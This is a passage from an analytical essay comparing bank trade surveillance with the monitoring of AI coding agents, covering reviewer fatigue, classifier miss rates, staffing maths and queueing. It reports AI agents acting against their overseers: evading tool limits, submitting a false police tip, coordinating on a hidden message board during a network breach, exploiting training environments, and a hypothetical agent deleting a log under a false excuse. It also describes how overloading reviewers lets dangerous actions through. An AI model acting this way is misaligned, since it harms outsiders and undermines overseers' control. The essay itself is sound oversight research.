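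The user may know better than anyone whether a strange command makes sense. But they also want the work finished, so they have a reason to dismiss the alert, much as a salesperson might not want to escalate a client's trade. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less.

OpenAI tested this monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One miss was a command that would have tried to kill every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. A developer that rates severity by the damage done will rate a near miss like this as low, so it won't appear in a count of moderate alerts.

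### Claude Code users approve 97% of requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user's permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests lead to "approval fatigue", a form of alert fatigue. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

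According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of requests. Pik (2026), who writes for a security vendor, gave an earlier figure of 93% and said users approve requests without reading them. The approval rate alone can't establish whether users read the requests, because nearly all the commands may be harmless.

Anthropic ran a test with known dangerous commands, which is much better evidence. Hightower (2026) and Hyrax, a software vendor, both report the results. People caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). People's catch rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

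Even early in a session, people missed about five of every six dangerous commands. If they had kept catching them at the early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 of the 1,053, only 36 more than they did. The decline may be a precise measure of approval fatigue, as Hyrax takes it to be, but breaks or shorter sessions could have prevented only a small share of the misses. Perhaps people couldn't tell the commands were dangerous, or assumed from the start that the agent could be trusted.

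Users seem to respond differently to plans. In Anthropic's data, they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual requests. Users may also reject plans because they prefer another approach, which has little to do with safety. A plan can also omit the harmful step, so even careful readers still need to check the commands.

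The classifier's 89% is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, since a program that blocked every command would score 100%. Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, says the classifier has two stages and that the first flags about 8.5% of harmless actions in real traffic. At that rate, a session with 50 harmless actions would have about four false flags. The second stage makes a further check, so users should see fewer wrong blocks than that.

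The classifier's miss rate varies enormously from test to test:

| Test | Share of dangerous or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparison with people | 11% |
| Overeager actions, as reported by Pik | 17% |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios in an outside test | 81% |

The last figure comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The tests may have used different versions of the classifier, but their difficulty probably accounts for much of the gap, since deliberately ambiguous cases should be harder than plainly dangerous commands. A developer who quotes one miss rate should therefore describe the cases used to measure it. In the comparison with people, the classifier and the people faced the same commands, so the classifier's advantage is more informative than its exact score.

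Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that roughly 10% of session transcripts at one customer included a denial by the classifier. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure is only a count, like OpenAI's 1,000 alerts. Somebody would have to read a sample of the denials to find out whether they stopped dangerous commands or harmless ones.

### A false police tip found two months late

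In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The tip went to spam, so it seems to have done little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The tip was one of several unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) divides them into four groups. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. The company says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It informed the agencies and suspended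 live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic's earlier practice may partly explain the delay. In August the company said that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. If the tip came from an evaluation outside the sample, nobody would have received an alert, and the delay would reflect incomplete coverage rather than reviewer fatigue.

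Two months is quick compared with the years some banks took to discover a broken data feed, but slow for a murder tip, which detectives might follow up the same day. A monitor like OpenAI's could have found the submission within half an hour of the session's end, letting Anthropic warn the police. It couldn't have prevented the submission, because an agent submits a form in a single action and prevention requires a check before that action.

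Anthropic has built a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An agent with permission to use the internet might still fill in the wrong form without triggering the classifier.

### Figures that are still hard to find

A bank can get several useful numbers from its own records, but equivalent numbers for AI agents are hard to find. The closest public figures often measure something else.

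| Figure | At banks | Nearest figure for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts, at every severity | About 650,000 a year from messages at one bank | About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months at OpenAI |
| False-alert share | Above 90%, and up to 99%, at firms in the A-Team study | An 8.5% false-positive rate for the first stage of Claude Code's classifier |
| Number of reviewers | 20 or fewer for message alerts at 80% of firms | The names of two teams at OpenAI |
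| Time per alert | 10 to 30 minutes for a first look at possible insider trading | OpenAI's 30 minutes for an alert to arrive |
| Reports to an outside body | 3,806 STORs to the FCA in 2025 | Six published OpenAI reports |

The developers may well have the missing numbers, and some may be public. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update, for example, has sections on evaluating its offline monitoring and responding to incidents. But outsiders would have trouble assembling a table of any one company's alerts at each stage from the monitor to a final decision.

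The six reports come from OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, and describe unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months. OpenAI reports voluntarily and chooses which cases to describe. Dividing the 1,000 alerts by six would not give a ratio comparable to PwC's, because the alerts and the reports cover different periods, and the reports may include behaviour that the coding monitor did not cover.

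AI developers arguably have better data than banks on how often human reviewers catch real problems. Anthropic tested people with commands known to be dangerous and counted how many they stopped, while comparable results for bank reviewers are hard to find. OpenAI could provide a similar measure for its monitor by publishing how many of its red-team sessions raised no alert.

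## Where the comparison between traders and AI agents fails

A trader can hide a conversation by using a private phone. An AI agent works on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can record everything it does. This makes agents easier to monitor in one respect, but they can do damage faster than traders can, and fewer outsiders watch them.

### Private phones and an improvised message board

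American financial firms must keep their staff's business messages. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, calls these records "the primary means of monitoring compliance", as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *SEC collects $390 million in latest crack down on off channel communications*. In 2021 the SEC began fining firms whose staff did business on apps their employers weren't recording, such as WhatsApp. In fiscal year 2024 it fined more than 70 firms a total of over $600 million, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Enforcement Chief Doubles Down on Need for Texting Crackdown* (2024). Combined fines from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) were approaching $3 billion by the time of Hedge Fund Law Report's *16 Firms Fined $81 Million in Latest SEC Electronic Communications Recordkeeping Settlements*.

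Some of the people sending these messages were supposed to be enforcing the rules. *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) describes senior managers who messaged junior staff they supervised. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, called the campaign a "cash cow" for the agency. The fines punished missing records rather than proven market abuse, but the firms' monitors could not have flagged any market abuse those messages contained.

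The closest equivalent so far to a trader's private phone in an AI company is probably the message board that OpenAI's agents used before and during the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used it to coordinate over several days without permission. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that they had improvised it inside a tool for storing software. The board was on OpenAI's own systems, so staff could read it once they knew it mattered, whereas a bank can't read messages on a phone it doesn't own. But a developer has to treat every place where agents can leave text for each other as a communication channel.

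Developers can also read an agent's written reasoning, while a bank can only infer what a trader intended. But that reasoning may leave out what is driving the agent's actions, so it is more useful for confirming an alert than for dismissing one. A written plan to get around a security block gives the reviewer a strong reason to escalate, but if an agent deletes a log and writes that it is saving disk space, the reviewer still has to check whether that is true.

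### One fault in every copy

Traders have different habits, so catching one spoofing reveals little about the others. Copies of an AI model share the same weights, the numbers that training produced, so a fault in one copy is probably present in the rest. A developer who confirms one bad run can therefore search the other runs for the same behaviour, then correct the model or its instructions for every copy at once.

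AI agents that are copies of one model may all misbehave in the same way, so a single blind spot in the monitor can hide the misconduct of every copy. Suppose a monitor misses one in five methods of smuggling out information. If ten traders each pick a method independently at random, the monitor will catch 80% of them on average, and the chance that it misses all ten is about one in ten million. If ten copies of a model all use the same randomly chosen method, the average catch rate is still 80%, but the monitor either catches all ten or misses all ten, and the chance that it misses them is one in five. A monitor that runs on a similar model may also share the fault it is supposed to detect.

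Shared faults also make a reviewer's decision matter more. If 40 alerts have the same cause, one careful review can settle all of them. But if the reviewer wrongly dismisses the cause, the developer closes 40 real alerts.

Training can spread a bad habit further than a bonus can, because a bonus affects one trader, while every later copy of an agent runs on the model that learned the habit. Sabin reports that in one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their environment when the tools they were meant to use didn't work, and that some were rewarded for it.

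Copies of an AI agent may also be less likely than human colleagues to report one another. Firm B found its coding mistake because somebody in the front office reported a trade, and one of JPMorgan's own traders alleged spoofing. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, covers 1,206 of OpenAI's agents. About 700 of their transcripts showed signs that the agent took part in the attack. Three agents considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

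This difference between traders and AI agents is one of degree. Traders at different banks colluded over government bonds, and copies of an agent can behave very differently when given different tasks. About 500 of the 1,206 transcripts showed no sign that the agent took part in the attack.

### Running the same case again

A developer can restart an agent from an earlier point in its run to see whether it would take the same action again, provided they saved the files and tool outputs as well as the messages. A bank can't rerun a trader's decision this way.

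Suppose an agent deletes a log that records one of its mistakes, and its stated reason is to save disk space. The developer could test this by rerunning the last few steps 50 times with the original log and 50 times with the mistake removed from it. If the agent deletes the original log 20 times and the edited one only once, disk space is a poor explanation. If it deletes both about equally often, the explanation is more plausible.

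Rare behaviour is harder to reproduce. If an agent does something in one run in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it again. Reruns also have to happen where the agent can't do real damage, and the agent may behave differently there.

Even so, being able to rerun an agent gives developers a large advantage over banks. Developers can also produce thousands of bad runs to test a monitor on, although making them realistic takes work. Banks depend mostly on the few real cases that somebody happened to catch.

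### Harm in minutes or weeks

Late detection is less useful with agents than with traders, which makes agents harder to monitor. A bank can still do some good by reporting insider dealing months late, but Pramod and colleagues found that an agent can finish an attack within two messages of the first harmful step. There is also little reason to expect the threat of prison to restrain an agent, so reviewing its runs afterwards prevents future harm only if the developer uses the findings to change the model or what it can access.

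The Hugging Face breach, however, built up over weeks. According to Sabin, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board about a month before a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using the board to move through the network, and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, 19 days after the alert.

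The staff investigated a real alert and found out what the agents were doing, but misjudged how serious it was. Alert fatigue seems an unlikely explanation, since they didn't simply dismiss the alert. A clear rule to stop the evaluation after any unauthorised movement through the network might have helped more than a faster monitor.

### Who has to report

Banks must report reasonable suspicions, and failing to do so can cost them far more than reporting an honest trade, as U.S. Bank's penalties show. The FCA can close a weak STOR. Banks therefore have reason to over-report, although 3,806 STORs in a year is not a large number.

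This incentive at least works against reviewers' tendency to close too many alerts. AI companies may have a harder problem because their incentives could favor closing alerts. Escalating one can stop a colleague's work, and the company may have no duty to tell anyone about it.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models that include incident-reporting requirements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A California State Assembly analysis of the state's bill, SB 53, describes a deadline of 15 days for reporting a critical incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

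But the state said that the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI revealed its role anyway. It then asked California to extend the law, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state published recommendations for wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The governor has already signed a law creating a registry of AI auditors.

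Lawsuits give developers another reason to monitor their agents. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI, arguing that a lack of safeguards led to the breach, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The threat of a lawsuit could also make a company wary of keeping records, because a reviewer's note that an alert looked serious might end up in court. Banks have the same worry, but the law requires them to record their analysis.

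At the federal level, AI developers' safety commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a White House accord in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

In December the White House added deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company promised to set up its own safety-monitoring team and bring in an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee to review their compliance by then.

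The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could hire one on time and receive no findings for a year. An auditor who read only the company's procedures, and not actual alerts and closed cases, could also be misled as easily as Citigroup's board was.

### Who else is watching

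Exchanges monitor trading too, and regulators can ask a bank about trades that its own monitor missed, as the FCA did with Firm A.

A second observer can also help a bank estimate how much it misses. Suppose a bank's monitor finds 40 cases of manipulation and an exchange independently finds 30, with 20 cases found by both. The bank found 20 of the exchange's 30, so its catch rate is roughly 67%, which suggests about 60 cases in all, including ten that neither found. If both tend to find the same easy cases, the true catch rate is lower.

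An agent that works entirely inside a company may have no observer outside it. OpenAI's agents came to an outsider's attention when they attacked Hugging Face. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had quietly altered OpenAI's research files instead, no other company would have had reason to notice.

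Developers do have some advantages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organisation governing every agent in a system controls the whole system, but loses that control when its agents deal with other organisations' agents. An AI company can stop all its internal agents at once, whereas a bank can't stop its clients from trading elsewhere. The company could also run a second monitor on the same records, but if both monitors use similar models, they may find the same easy cases and make the catch rate look higher than it is.

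### Card fraud and insider threats

Card-fraud monitoring matches the timing of AI agent monitoring more closely than trade surveillance does. The bank has to judge a payment before it goes through, and can hold it while asking the cardholder whether it is genuine. The cardholder often answers within minutes, and people who later find a fraudulent charge tend to report it, so the bank learns about many of its mistakes.

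A user who approves an agent's commands is in a position similar to the cardholder's. But people usually know whether they bought something, whereas a user may not know what a command will do. Banks can refund a payment, but nobody can take back stolen data. And if an agent slips a flaw into code, there may be no victim who checks for it the way a cardholder checks a monthly statement.

Insider-threat monitoring looks for employees who misuse their access, such as an engineer who copies the customer database a week before resigning. It matches the harm an AI agent can do better than trade surveillance does. Like the engineer, an agent may have a legitimate reason to open sensitive files, and the Hugging Face breach looks much more like an insider attack than like market abuse. Security teams also limit what each account can reach, which reduces the damage when they miss an alert.

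Developers would probably learn more about when to block an action from card-fraud detection, and more about what an agent may access from insider-threat monitoring. Trade surveillance is more useful for studying the review queue because regulators have published detailed accounts of its failures. Comparable accounts of insider-threat teams are harder to find.

### Whether the comparison misleads

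A critic could argue that the comparison leads developers to work on the wrong problem. Many bank reviewers struggle because crude lexicons generate thousands of alerts a day, while the published figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come to about 50 items a week. A developer that copied the banks might hire a large department to read old alerts when it needed better coverage and tighter limits on access. The Hugging Face breach supports this view, because more reviewers would not have put the missing protections in place. OpenAI's monitor wasn't running on the agents, and according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' true capabilities.

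Defenders of the comparison can reply that reviewers have the same limits whatever they read. People need time to understand a case, and they grow less willing to raise an alarm when nearly everything is harmless, whether they are looking for guns, tumours or letters on a screen. Complete logs don't remove these limits, and they give people more to read. The figure of 50 items a week isn't fixed either, because Anthropic samples only a small share of much of its traffic. Reid and colleagues also warn of "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene".

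The defenders are right about time and probably right about rarity, but the two kinds of reviewer also have different options. A bank reviewer who is still unsure after four minutes can escalate the alert or close it, and the trade has already happened either way. Someone reviewing a running agent can pause it and find out more, as OpenAI's staff could have done on 27 June.

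## Setting the threshold and the number of reviewers for AI agents

Being able to pause an agent helps only if a reviewer has time to read the alert. A developer that lowers its monitor's threshold will flag more harmful runs, but it will also need more reviewers, and the extra false alerts may make those reviewers less accurate. The developer can roughly estimate whether the lower threshold is worthwhile with a few multiplications.

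### From runs per day to reviewers

The calculation starts with the number of alerts:

alerts = harmful runs × monitor's catch rate + harmless runs × false-positive rate

The alerts determine how many people need to be on duty:

reviewers = alerts × minutes per alert ÷ minutes each person can spend on alerts

The two catch rates multiply, as before:

combined catch rate = monitor's catch rate × reviewers' catch rate

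Suppose a developer's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, and 10 of them are harmful. Each alert takes 10 minutes to review, and each reviewer can spend six hours a day on alerts. The developer is choosing between two alert thresholds. Every input is an assumption, including the reviewers' catch rates.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Monitor's catch rate | 80% | 60% |
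| False alerts a day | 1,000 | 100 |
| Real alerts a day | 8 | 6 |
| Review hours a day | 168 | 18 |
| Reviewers on duty | 28 | 3 |
| Reviewers' catch rate | 70% | 90% |
| Combined catch rate | 56% | 54% |

The low threshold takes 25 more reviewers and catches 5.6 harmful runs a day instead of 5.4, or one more every five days.

Each reviewer reads about 36 alerts a day at either threshold, so the larger team isn't more rushed. But only about one in 126 of the alerts its members read is real, instead of one in 18. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so a lower catch rate is plausible, but 70% is still a guess. If the developer chose the low threshold and hired only three people, they would have about a minute for each alert, and even 70% would be optimistic.

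The figures of 28 and 3 are the numbers of reviewers on duty each day. If the agents run seven days a week and each reviewer works five, the developer has to employ about 40 reviewers instead of 28, or 5 instead of 3, before allowing for holidays.

### When the larger team is worth it

If the small team catches 90% of its real alerts, the larger team has to catch more than 67.5% of its own to find more in total. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

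| What changes | Reviewers, low threshold | Reviewers, high threshold | Extra harmful runs caught a day at the low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Reviewers catch 90% at both thresholds | 28 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Reviewers catch 60% at the low threshold | 28 | 3 | −0.6 |
| An alert takes 30 minutes | 84 | 9 | 0.2 |
| 100 runs a day are harmful | 30 | 5 | 2 |

If a reviewer costs $600 a day, 25 more cost $15,000 a day. Under the starting assumptions, the developer pays $75,000 for each extra harmful run it catches. If reviewers catch 90% at both thresholds, it pays about $8,300 for each. So it would be sensible to measure the reviewers' catch rate before hiring more.

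The average understates how much reviewer time each additional real alert takes. At the low threshold, reviewers spend an average of 21 hours for each real alert in the queue. But the 902 alerts that only the low threshold raises include just two real ones, so reviewers spend 75 hours for each of those two.

The developer could put these weaker alerts in a separate queue, so that reviewers don't start dismissing the strong ones too. If the same 28 people still catch 90% of the real alerts in the strong queue and only 30% in the weak one, they would catch 6 harmful runs a day, compared with 5.6 from the mixed queue.

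At the 10% limit on false positives that Pramod and colleagues set, this developer would need about 278 reviewers.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, replaces the guess about reviewers' accuracy with an assumed fatigue curve. Turan wrote out and labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying code to a test server. The labels were safe for 42 actions, needing approval for 52 and to be blocked for 31, and Turan counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the others went to a simulated reviewer with this reliability:

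r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has received so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to that capacity. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further action until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 80% at the 35th action and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions that the system should escalate.

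| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when everything was escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions ran unseen when the system escalated too little, but escalating everything used up the reviewer's attention on safe actions, and the reviewer then approved dangerous ones. Before adding fatigue to the simulation, Turan calculated which threshold gave the lowest total penalty, counting a false alarm as 1 and an automatically allowed action from the "blocked" group as 50. By that measure, the system should have escalated almost everything. In the same simulation, someone could get a dangerous action approved by deliberately overloading the reviewer.

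The result depends on the curve for reviewer accuracy, which Turan assumed rather than measured. The assumed decline may be too steep, since baggage screeners have worked for an hour without getting worse. The assumed starting accuracy seems too high, since people using Claude Code missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

The order of the actions may also have affected the result. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the list, the formula would give miss rates of about 61%, 52% and 36% when the system escalated everything. Turan's figures are higher, probably because more of the dangerous actions came late, when the reviewer was tired. A different order might narrow the gap between escalating everything and escalating 64%.

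Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, whereas almost all actions in a real queue are harmless. The labels are also debatable. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. A developer therefore shouldn't adopt 64% as a target. But the simulation does give a reason to check whether reviewers catch fewer dangerous actions as the queue grows. If they do, lowering the threshold could make the system less safe.

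### Deferring to people who are busy or tired

Turan's work builds on research into learning to defer, in which an AI system either decides a case itself or gives it to a person. The designers of most early systems assumed the person was always available and equally reliable all day.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) dropped the first assumption. Its system, DeCCaF, handles alerts about possibly fraudulent bank account applications. It learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to judge a given alert correctly. It then divides each batch of alerts among the analysts and an AI classifier to minimize the expected cost of errors, without giving any analyst more alerts than they have time for.

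Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with nine simulated analysts on a million synthetic applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. It cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, though in one of the six settings it did no better than assigning alerts at random. DeCCaF can keep to a limit of 36 alerts a day, but it can't help decide whether 36 is the right limit, because the simulated analysts' error rates didn't depend on how many alerts they received.

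The method could also be unfair to the best analysts. If they receive the hardest alerts, they may make more mistakes than their colleagues and look worse in performance reviews. Alves and colleagues suggest giving all analysts some randomly chosen alerts as well, and comparing their performance on those.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that accounts for human fatigue when assigning cases. FALCON counts the cases it has already given a reviewer in a session and models their accuracy as rising during a short warm-up, peaking, and then falling along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. It is trained to give the reviewer the cases where they will help most, while keeping their total workload within upper and lower limits.

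In tests with simulated people, FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods on all four sets of images. On one set, its advantage over the best earlier method was about five percentage points when the simulated person tired quickly and less than one point when they hardly tired. FALCON also did best when Zhang and colleagues used a fatigue curve from real mammogram readers, who correctly recalled 78% of cases at first and 66% after 100 readings. However, FALCON treats every case as equally tiring, which would be a poor assumption for agent runs that take from two minutes to over an hour to read.

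A fixed curve can also have the wrong shape. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Their false alarms increased over time, while those of airport screeners in a four-hour test decreased. The paper's system assumes no particular curve. It tracks whether the person's recent decisions were right and defers to them less when they start making mistakes. It outperformed methods that ignored time in tests with simulated experts, some of whom were modelled on how real image labellers' performance varied.

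A system like this needs quick feedback on whether a decision was right, which reviewers of agent runs rarely get. Seeded cases could provide it. Two a day are too few to show that one reviewer is having a bad afternoon, but a team of 28 would produce 280 results in a five-day week, which may be enough to show whether reviewers miss more at the end of a shift.

Reid and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of workload directly. The developer has people judge a set of past cases with plenty of time, then puts the same kinds of cases into the normal queue and compares the results. Doing this at both thresholds would replace the 70% and 90% in the worked example with measured figures.

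### Spare capacity for a surge

Three reviewers can handle 106 alerts a day only if alerts arrive at a convenient pace. Since alerts arrive irregularly, some have to wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula to estimate how long work waits for human attention. For a review team, it becomes:

average wait = (ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)) × ((1 + c²) ÷ 2) × (minutes per alert ÷ number of reviewers)

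Here ρ is the share of the team's time spent on alerts. The second factor measures how much review times vary, where c² is their variance divided by the square of their average. The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random around a steady rate and treats the team as one very fast reviewer.

At the high threshold, three reviewers are busy 98% of the time. If review times vary a fair amount (c² = 1), an alert waits about three working hours on average. Adding a fourth reviewer cuts the busy time to 74% and the average wait to seven minutes. At the low threshold, 28 reviewers have almost no spare time, so their backlog would keep growing. Adding two more would bring the average wait down to about five minutes. The larger team needs much less spare capacity relative to its size.

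Unpredictable review times make waits longer. Suppose nine alerts in ten take 4 minutes to review and the tenth takes 64. The average is 10 minutes, but alerts would wait more than four times as long as if every review took exactly 10.

Real surges can be worse than the formula suggests, because a fault in one model can set off the same alert in thousands of runs. If a faulty update adds 500 alerts in a day, four reviewers who can handle 38 extra alerts a day will need about 13 working days to catch up. Three reviewers, who can handle only two extra alerts a day, would need 250 working days. Grouping the alerts by cause would shorten the backlog.

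Agents also work at night. If a developer wants at least one person reading alerts at all times, it has to cover 168 hours a week. If each reviewer has 30 hours a week for alerts, that takes six people, even if one could easily handle the number of alerts. With fewer reviewers, the developer could instead stop agents from taking risky actions overnight.

A long queue can also change what reviewers do. Bartolucci and Vivo model people who check AI-written drafts and can pass low-risk ones without reading them closely. In the model, a draft is worth checking if its chance of containing an error is above:

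cost of the reviewer's time ÷ (effectiveness of checking × loss from a missed error)

When other work is waiting, the reviewer's time becomes more valuable, and this minimum rises. In one example, risky drafts became more common and the minimum rose from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewers let through more risky drafts just when there were more of them. They did this because each long check would have delayed everything else, not because they were tired or careless. If people who review agents behave the same way, spare capacity protects the quality of their decisions as well as their speed.

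### Which alerts people should read

Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle low-risk actions that a developer can reverse. People would review actions that are irreversible, have serious consequences, affect outsiders, are unlike anything the agent has done before, or get an uncertain result from the automated system. The developer can set thresholds the same way, using the low one only where an agent could do serious damage.

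Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 daily runs can send data outside the company or change a live product, and these include 6 of the 10 harmful runs. The developer uses the low threshold for these runs and the high threshold for the rest. The monitor then raises about 152 alerts a day, which five reviewers can read, and flags 7.2 of the 10 harmful runs. If the reviewers recognise 90% of the harmful runs flagged, they catch 6.5 a day, more than the 28 reviewers caught in the first example.

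Some evidence suggests that concentrating on fewer cases helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which choosing cases to escalate caught roughly 15% more of the bad ones than overseeing everything, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The paper attributes this to people looking less closely at each case when they have to look at every one. But its author hasn't measured how long reviewers take or how many defects they miss under the paper's own design.

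The developer could also have an AI model read the alerts first. Suppose the developer uses the low threshold everywhere, and the model closes 90% of the false alerts but also 5% of the real ones. Human reviewers would then receive 108 alerts a day, about as many as at the high threshold. If three reviewers recognised 90% of the real alerts among these, they would catch 6.8 harmful runs a day.

| Arrangement | Alerts people read a day | Minimum reviewers on duty | Harmful runs caught, out of 10 |
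|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 106 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Low threshold | 1,008 | 28 | 5.6 |
| Low threshold, with weak alerts in a separate queue | 1,008 | 28 | 6.0 |
| Low threshold for high-risk runs only | 152 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Low threshold, with AI reading first | 108 | 3 | 6.8 |

The result in the last row depends heavily on how many real alerts the AI reader passes on. If it passed on only 75% of them, the developer would do no better than with the high threshold. This could easily happen if the AI reader and the monitor ran on similar models and the same excuses misled both. The developer therefore has to test the reader on seeded cases that the monitor flags. Some developers may still have little choice but to use an AI reader, because if a monitor gives many harmless runs its top score, no threshold can make the queue short.

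An AI reader can also prepare alerts for human reviewers instead of closing them. It should help reviewers find where the problem started as well as the step that looked suspicious. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run but became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and the agents usually ignored it. The errors were mostly ordinary mistakes, so deliberate sabotage may look different. But an AI reader that quotes the contradictory evidence could save a reviewer from searching a long run for it.

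Reviews can get faster on average while the queue gets longer. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI assistance cut the average time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but missed errors led to long repair jobs, so task times varied much more. Tasks waited longer with AI assistance unless people would have been busy more than about 76% of the time without it. A misleading summary could lengthen a review team's queue in the same way if someone later has to reopen the case and reread the whole run.

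### Budgets based on headcount or on missed harm

The developer can base its review budget on the team it already has. Three reviewers can read 108 alerts a day, so it raises the threshold until the monitor produces no more than that. With a risk-based budget, the developer first decides how many harmful runs it can tolerate missing, then looks for a threshold and a number of reviewers that keep misses within that limit.

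Suppose the developer will accept four missed runs a day out of 10. The two simple arrangements miss more than that, 4.6 with the high threshold and 4.4 with the low one. The other three meet the target. Having AI read first needs the fewest reviewers, if the AI reader is as good as assumed. Using the low threshold only for high-risk runs takes two more reviewers and depends on the developer correctly identifying those runs.

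The developer also has to decide whether to limit the number of harmful runs it misses or the share. If its agents do twice as much work and harmful runs rise from 10 a day to 20, missing 40% means missing eight a day instead of four. To keep missing only four, the developer would need to catch 80% of harmful runs. If the monitor flags 80% of them, the reviewers would have to recognise every harmful run it flags. If the harm is serious, a limit on the number makes more sense, because the people affected gain nothing from the agents' additional harmless runs.

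Different kinds of harm need different limits. A developer might tolerate several careless deletions a day if it has backups, but no thefts of customer data. No review team can guarantee zero thefts, so a developer with a limit of zero has to keep most agents away from that data or require approval before anything leaves the company.

A weakness of risk-based budgets is that nobody knows how many runs are harmful. The "10" in the example is a guess, and the developer might find only five or six. But it can set targets for things it can measure, such as the share of seeded thefts that reviewers catch and the number of harmful runs in its samples. A headcount budget is easier to plan, and it may be safe if the developer acts on what its samples show, which U.S. Bank failed to do.

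### Time for sampling

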